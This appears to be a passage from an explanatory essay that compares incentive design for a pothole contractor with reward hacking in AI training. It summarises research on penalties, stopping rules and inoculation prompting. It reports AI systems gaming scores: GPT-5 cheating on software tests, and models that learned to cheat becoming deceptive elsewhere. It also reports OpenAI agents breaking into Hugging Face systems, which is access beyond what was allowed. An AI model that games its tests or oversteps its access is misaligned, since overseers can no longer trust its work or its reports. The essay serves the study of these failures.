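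Assigning counted and uncounted tasks to different workers requires more people and more coordination, and it loses the benefit when doing one task helps with the other. A teacher who drills reading in the morning knows which children need a different book in the afternoon, but a second teacher would have to find out. Separation also fails when quantity and quality depend on the same act, because a city can't hire one worker to fill a pothole quickly and another to fill the same pothole well.

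### How often to check

Inspection works best against fabrication. The calculation is the same as for a bred animal, except that a false claim costs the contractor nothing to make. If the city pays w for each hole, catches a false claim with probability q, refuses to pay for it and charges a fine of F, the claim loses money on average when

q > w / (w + F)

If the city pays $100 a hole and fines people $200 for a false claim, it has to catch more than a third of false claims to make them unprofitable. The table gives the threshold for other payments and fines.

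| Payment per hole | Fine of $200 | Fine of $900 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 33% | 10% |
| $50 | 20% | 5.3% |
| $10 | 4.8% | 1.1% |

Inspections work well with a lower piece rate, because fewer of them are needed. If the fine is $200, a city that pays a wage plus $10 a hole needs about a seventh as many inspections as one that pays $100 a hole.

Combining a huge fine with very few inspections, as the table might suggest, is risky for honest contractors because inspectors make mistakes. Suppose inspectors wrongly reject 2% of the genuine repairs they check. At the threshold, these mistakes cost an honest contractor an average of $2 per repair whatever the fine is, because a higher fine comes with fewer inspections. But with a fine of $9,900 and a 1% inspection rate, a single mistake costs the contractor $10,000, the profit on 333 sound repairs. Few honest firms would bid for that contract, and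 one with no other income might go bankrupt before paying the fine.

A cheaper improvement is to recheck every claim after finding a false one. Suppose the city inspects a random 10% of claims and charges $200 for each false one. This doesn't deter fraud, because each false claim still earns the contractor an average of $70 and it can submit as many as it likes. If the city instead responds to one discovery by rechecking every claim, and refuses and fines each false one, the contractor's average profit is $70 from one false claim, $86 from two and $56 from three, and it loses money with four. This limits the fraud to about two holes without increasing the number of random inspections. The sample has to be random, because if an inspector always visits the main roads, the contractor will learn to invent holes elsewhere.

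Bad repairs are harder to deter. A bad repair earns the contractor $75 and a sound one $30, so with a $200 fine the contractor prefers sound work if the city catches more than 15% of the bad ones. But an inspector who recognises only one bad repair in four on the day it is made would have to inspect 60% of all repairs to reach that rate. By spring the bad ones are obvious, and inspecting 15% would be enough, but the city then has to withhold payment until the inspection or risk finding that the contractor has gone out of business. Safelite avoided this problem by making installers redo faulty work unpaid.

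Inspections don't help, however frequent, if the inspector gains from a high count, as Wells Fargo's managers did. An accurate count also doesn't deter an agent who produces items so that they can be counted. The refrigerant factories produced the gas they claimed credits for destroying, and they really did destroy it.

### Adding a measure

If a count leads the agent to put effort into the wrong tasks, a second measure can redirect that effort. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie (1994) found in *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* that an extra measure can help either by reducing noise or by bringing the agent's effort closer to what the principal wants.

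In the worst version of the example with two kinds of street, a unit of effort adds 1.8 to the value on a busy street and 0.2 on a quiet one, while its effects on the count are the other way round. Suppose the city also measures how smoothly traffic moves on busy streets. Each unit of effort on a busy street adds 1 to this measure, and effort on a quiet street adds nothing. The city wants the contractor to earn exactly what each unit of effort is worth, so it chooses a rate b₁ for the count and b₂ for traffic such that

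0.2b₁ + b₂ = 1.8 on busy streets

1.8b₁ = 0.2 on quiet streets

The answer is about 0.11 for the count and 1.78 for traffic. The surplus rises from 0.04 to 0.82, the best possible.

Two measures were enough because the contractor had only two kinds of street to choose between. With twenty kinds, the city would generally need twenty measures that each respond differently to the work. If the traffic measure is noisy and the contractor dislikes risk, the city has to lower the rate it pays on that measure, which brings back some of the distortion.

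Adding a second measure can worsen the distortion if it is much easier to raise than the first, as brevity was when Li and colleagues rewarded it alongside correct mathematics.

### Paying for the outcome

The city could pay a flat monthly fee for a district and deduct money for every open hole an inspector finds there, instead of paying for each hole filled. The contractor then has nothing to gain from digging holes, splitting them or inventing them.

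The incentive to do bad repairs can disappear too. Suppose a sound repair lasts a year and a bad one lasts three months. Keeping a hole closed for a year costs the contractor $70 with one sound repair or $100 with four bad ones, so the contractor prefers sound work even if nobody judges its quality.

The contractor now bears the risk of the weather. A hard winter that opens 200 extra holes costs $14,000 in sound repairs, and a contractor who fears such a winter will ask for a higher fee every year. The incentive to make sound repairs also weakens in the last three months of the contract, when a bad repair costs $45 less and lasts until the contract ends. Someone still has to count the open holes, and the contractor can hide one by filling it with loose gravel the night before an inspection.

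Outcomes are also a poor basis for pay when many agents share them. If Fort Benning had paid its hunters according to how few pigs were left, and 200 hunters had split the reward equally, a hunter who shot a pig would have received only 0.5% of what the army paid for its removal. Each hunter would have had little reason to hunt.

### Judgement backed by a relationship

A supervisor who drives around in spring can notice hurried repairs and suspiciously fresh holes that no formula covers. The city could promise a bonus for good work and let the supervisor decide whether the contractor has earned it. But a court can't enforce that promise because nobody can prove whether the work was good, so the contractor has to trust the city to pay.

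George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy modelled firms' promises to pay bonuses based on subjective assessments of performance in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994). In their model, a firm keeps its promise only while the cooperation it would lose by breaking it is worth more than the bonuses it would save.

Suppose the city owes the contractor a bonus of $5,000. If it refuses to pay, the contractor never trusts it again, and the city has to go back to paying by the count alone. If the arrangement based on trust is worth $800 a year more to the city than paying by the count alone, and the city discounts the future at 10% a year, it would lose $8,000 by refusing, so it pays. If a better count reduces the advantage of trust to $400 a year, the city would lose only $4,000, so it keeps the $5,000, and the contractor can no longer rely on the promise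 of a bonus.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy showed that when the objective measure is close enough to perfect, a firm can't credibly promise bonuses based on its judgement, because it could break the promise and do well enough by paying on the measure alone. They also found that in some circumstances a better count makes the ongoing relationship more valuable, which gives the firm more to lose by breaking its promise and lets it rely more on judgement. Whether a principal should use less discretion when the count improves therefore depends on how much the improvement helps the fallback and how much it helps the relationship.

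Discretionary bonuses can also be gamed, since an agent can put effort into pleasing the supervisor instead of improving the streets. They also suit long relationships better than short ones. If the city would pay a bonus only to protect its reputation with a contractor, a contractor hired for one summer has no reason to expect it.

### Keeping the formula secret

An agent who doesn't know which measure will determine pay has a reason to spread effort across tasks. Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks, and the principal will flip a coin afterwards to decide which task pays $10 an hour. Spending all ten hours on one task earns either $100 or nothing, while spending five on each guarantees $50. The average pay is the same, so a worker who dislikes risk divides the time evenly, and the principal gets both tasks done.

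Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer (2018) found in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* that keeping the pay formula secret leads the agent to balance effort more evenly across tasks than disclosing it does, but makes the agent bear more risk for the same amount of work. Secrecy is more likely to be worthwhile when the principal badly needs both tasks done and the agent only slightly prefers one of them.

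Keeping the formula secret also leads agents to guess at it. Some Amazon staff distrusted even a plain assurance about token counts, so a principal who actually hides the formula can expect rumours at least as strong.

Choosing the pay formula at random leads people to balance their effort because they dislike risk. A system trained to raise its average score gains nothing by hedging, so random choice alone would not have the same effect on it. Hiding the details of a test still helps, because a programmer can't store the answer to a question they have never seen.

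### Stopping the training early

Stopping training when the true quality of a model's answers peaks would prevent the later decline, but the score keeps rising past that point, so developers can't use it to find the peak.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found a stopping rule that needs only an estimate of how wrong the score could be. They draw the score and the value as arrows, much as Gibbons did for the contractor, and assume that the angle between the arrows is at most θ. Each round of training changes how often the system takes each action in each situation. The rule is to stop when

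gain in score / size of the change in behaviour < sin θ × L

where L is the length of the score's arrow, which is also the largest gain that a change of one unit could bring. If θ is 30°, the developer stops once training yields less than half of that largest gain. If θ is 10°, training can continue until the yield is about a sixth.

If the value's arrow lies within 30° of the score's, and the next change in behaviour points less than 60° away from the score's arrow, then the change is less than 90° from the value's arrow and can't reduce the value. Any change that yields more than half of the largest possible gain in the score points less than 60° away from the score's arrow, because the cosine of 60° is ½.

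Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases without the rule, but never fell when the rule was used. Stopping early also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the type and size of the world, because the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle might start to fall, even though most of them would have kept rising.

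This rule is therefore best suited to cases where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement. It also requires the developer to know how far the score is from the value (θ). If the estimate of θ is too low, the system can do as badly as it would without the rule. Expert judgement of a sample of behaviour can help to estimate θ, but calculating how a large system's behaviour has changed takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results.

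### Penalising departure from trusted behaviour

Developers more often let training run and charge the system for moving away from a version they trust, usually the model as it was before this training. The system then aims for the highest value of

E[U(π)] − β × D(π‖π₀)

where U is the score, π is the new model's behaviour, π₀ is the trusted model's behaviour and β sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single answer to a question, it is

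D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x))

added up over all possible answers x. It is zero if the two models give every answer equally often, and large if the new model often gives answers that the trusted one almost never gave.

The penalty rests on the sensible idea that a score is most reliable for familiar kinds of answer. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail completely when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size increases. A system can then raise its average score without limit by occasionally giving vastly overrated answers, because the penalty depends on how often it gives them, not on how high they score.

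For example, suppose the trusted model has a 1 in t³ chance of giving an answer that scores above t, and that the highest scores are all errors. The new model can add 10 to its average score in any of these ways.

| Score of the overrated answers | How often the trusted model gives them | How often the new model gives them | KL divergence | Square root of chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
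| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 316 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10,000 |

The more extreme the error, the less often the system needs to exploit it and the smaller the KL penalty. In the last row, the new model behaves like the trusted one 99,999 times out of 100,000, so its answers are hardly any better, but its score is 10 higher.

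If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, this trick is an inefficient way to raise the average. Fewer than one in 10²³ of the trusted model's answers would score 10 or more. Giving such answers a tenth of the time raises the average by 1 but gives a KL divergence of about 5, while shifting the whole curve up by 1 gives a divergence of 0.5. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and there is no limit on how good answers can get.

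Kwa and colleagues then examined two publicly available reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models overrated. Using the best of these strings 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, a very small gain for a KL divergence of about 13. So the failure does not describe how those models behaved in 2024. Kwa and colleagues think later sources of reward could be different, since heavy tails are common in the real world, and they doubt that real errors are independent of true quality.

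Capping the score prevents this particular failure, but it does not prevent all cheating. GPT-5 cheated on software tests, even though a program can do no better than pass them.

### A penalty on where the behaviour leads

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose two changes to the penalty. They start from scores that correlate with the true value as long as the system behaves like the trusted policy. In one traffic simulation, average speed is a good guide to commuting time while the cars drive as people do. But when they trained a system to raise average speed, it made its cars block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars stuck behind the blockage never got on.

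Their system maximises

J(π, R̃) − λ√χ²(μ‖μ₀), with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where J(π, R̃) is the average score. μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the new and trusted policies, which record how often each policy is in a given situation and takes a given action. σ is the standard deviation of the score under the trusted policy, and r is its correlation with the true value there. If r is 0.95, λ is about 0.31σ, and if r is only 0.8, it is 0.6σ, so a less reliable score brings a stronger penalty.

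The chi-squared divergence, χ², replaces KL because it grows much faster when the system does things the trusted policy almost never did. In the table above, its square root rises from 316 to 10,000 while KL shrinks towards zero. The other change is to compare whole occupancy measures instead of actions. An insulin pump that gives slightly less insulin at each moment has hardly changed its actions, but after some hours the patient's blood sugar may be far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy reflects the situations that actions lead to, which a penalty on actions misses.

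Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the formula, suitably scaled, gives a lower limit on how much the true value has improved. They tested it in simulations where they knew the true value. Higher figures are better, and those for traffic and blood sugar are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Blood sugar | Pandemic policy | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
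| Trained on the score, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true value | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | – |

Both penalties prevent the disaster in the second row. The new penalty does much better at controlling blood sugar, where the ordinary one left patients no better off than the trusted policy did. For the chatbot, actions and occupancy are equivalent because it gives one answer and stops. Its gain of 0.13 over KL is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that the new penalty is better there.

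The results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because the researchers tried several strengths and reported the one with the highest true value. A developer who could measure the true value would have less need of a penalty. Any such penalty also limits how much a system can improve on the policy it has to resemble. In the pandemic simulation, training on the true value reached −2.65, and neither penalty in the table came close.

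### Discounting doubtful scores

A developer can also lower an answer's score when judges disagree about it. Suppose three reward models each give one answer a 6, while another answer gets 12, 3 and 6. The second answer has the higher average, 7, but its standard deviation is about 4.6. If the developer subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the first answer ranks higher, with 6 against about 2.4.

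Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives less weight to an action when the system's own estimates of how well it will turn out differ widely, or when the people rating the system's behaviour disagree widely. In simple grid worlds and simulated robot control, the method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The human raters were also simulated, which made their disagreements tidier than real ones would be.

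The method assumes that the score is most wrong where the judges disagree most. That is reasonable for strange behaviour that nobody has rated before, but it doesn't help when all the judges share a mistake. If every reward model overrates long answers, their scores for a padded answer will agree and still be wrong. Li and colleagues make the same point about earlier methods that combine several reward models.

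Their remedy addresses a different problem, in which an easy extra reward crowds out the main one. The system earns credit for the extra goal, such as brevity, only when it also meets the main goal. A correct long answer earns something, a correct short one earns more, and a wrong short one earns nothing. With this rule, Qwen3-4B solved more than twice as many mathematics problems as when the two rewards were simply added together, and its answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

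The rule requires one goal to be designated as the main one. To choose it, Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each reward alone and select the reward that changes its behaviour least, on the theory that a reward that is easy to game changes behaviour a lot very quickly. This method selected correctness in every setting they tried. It might choose the wrong goal if the real one required a large change in behaviour, and it offers no protection if the main goal is itself easy to fake.

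### Asking for the bad behaviour

Developers who can't stop a system from gaming its score in training may still be able to limit what it learns from doing so. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) do this in *Inoculation Prompting* by explicitly requesting the unwanted behaviour during training. For instance, when the training examples contain code that passes the given tests but fails on everything else, the instructions ask for such code. The model then has less reason to learn to write it when nobody asks. The developer removes the request after training.

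Wichers and colleagues report that training models with instructions that bring out the unwanted behaviour prevents them from learning it, and does little harm to the skills the training was meant to teach. They also found that developers can choose the wording by testing instructions before training, because those that bring out more of the unwanted behaviour at that stage offer better protection when used in training.

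The same idea explains why misconduct spread less in Anthropic's experiment when the instructions described exploiting the score as acceptable. A city could similarly tell a contractor that one practice contract is a game in which the highest bill wins. The contractor might cheat freely on that contract and still be honest on the next real job.

The protection can be limited. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes eight copies of GPT-4.1 that researchers trained on insecure code, with an instruction telling the model it was a malicious, evil assistant. Earlier work had found that such an instruction stops the insecure code from making a model misbehave in general. But these copies still gave misaligned answers under various other instructions, including harmless ones. A developer who runs only the usual tests on such a model could wrongly conclude that the problem is gone.

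*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the training instruction as a trigger that, if repeated word for word or closely paraphrased, could later reactivate the misconduct. It tests further training in which the model sees the trigger but has to answer as it would have without it. This addresses the triggers a developer knows about, but a user may stumble on one that nobody thought to include.

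### Narrower systems or better aims

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who co-wrote the study of Colombia's false positives, argues in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026) that AI companies are rewarding the wrong things in the wrong kind of system. He sees recent security breaches as signs of "distorted intelligence", not of machines too clever to control. Companies train models hard on imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement, completed tasks and test results, which produces cheating, overconfidence and flattery. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, their recorded reasoning included the line "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

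Acemoglu suspects that general-purpose models make the distortion worse. To improve a model at coding or law, a company adjusts the whole model, so each narrow measure may distort how the model behaves everywhere else. Acemoglu would confine models to clearly defined fields, such as legal work, and train them on simpler measures that are harder to game.

The proposal resembles Holmström and Milgrom's advice to give different tasks to different workers, and several findings support it. In the earlier calculation based on Wang and Huang's model, the developer can check 67% of what matters in a system with 5 tools, compared with 19% in a system with 20. Anthropic also found that models that learned to cheat at coding became more deceptive elsewhere, although Khursheed and colleagues found that cheating spread only slightly to different kinds of tasks. Acemoglu admits that nobody can be sure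 about the mechanism.

The call for simpler measures is less convincing. Counting rat tails was about as simple as a measure can be, and it still failed. A measure is protected when raising it takes the work the principal wants, and simplicity doesn't guarantee that. A formal proof checker has this property because the only practical way to satisfy it is to prove the theorem. Simple measures of legal work mostly lack it, because a client wants sound advice, discretion and a warning about risks they hadn't considered, and a simple score would leave out most of that.

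In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) objects to the restrictions themselves. He describes them as walls on use, and fears that they would stop people from discovering what AI is good for and leave experiments to a few companies. He also rejects the choice between superintelligence and distorted intelligence, since a system can be both. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as societies do with people, who have distortions of their own. That approach is reasonable for a contractor who overcharges for potholes, but much riskier if a single mistake could be very large, or if thousands of copies of a system make the same mistake at once.

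The main alternatives are to evaluate more of what matters and to give the system better aims so that it does good work where nobody checks. We can compare them using the coding assistant from Wang and Huang's model. Its evaluator rates tests at three times their true worth and ignores security. The evaluator drives half of the assistant's behaviour, and aims that the assistant has learned correctly drive the other half.

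| Change | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| The evaluator also checks security | 7.5 |
| The evaluator stops overrating tests | 7.6 |
| The evaluator drives a quarter of behaviour instead of half | 7.6 |
| Best possible | 7.9 |

With these figures, correcting the weight on something the evaluator already checks does slightly more good than checking something new. Relying more on absorbed aims helps just as much, and also covers features nobody has thought of. But this works only under the model's assumption that those aims are right. If the assistant had absorbed no concern for security, weakening the evaluator's influence would not make it write safer code.

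Developers find it hard to verify a system's aims from its behaviour in training. Richer evaluation is easier to verify, but it takes more effort as the work gets more complicated, and every addition gives the system another measure to raise. Narrowing the job reduces both problems but gives up all the work that falls outside it. That loss may be small for a job whose results a machine can check almost completely. For open-ended work, a developer probably has to rely on the system's aims.

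Someone also has to choose those aims, and Acemoglu asks whose objectives AI systems should serve, since the interests of AI executives differ so much from those of most workers. Gans agrees that people in AI companies build their own preferences into their systems, and mentions the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a constitution for its models without any public convention. A system that faithfully served its developer would still have the developer's incentive to produce a high count, just as an honest pothole crew would if its boss needed one.
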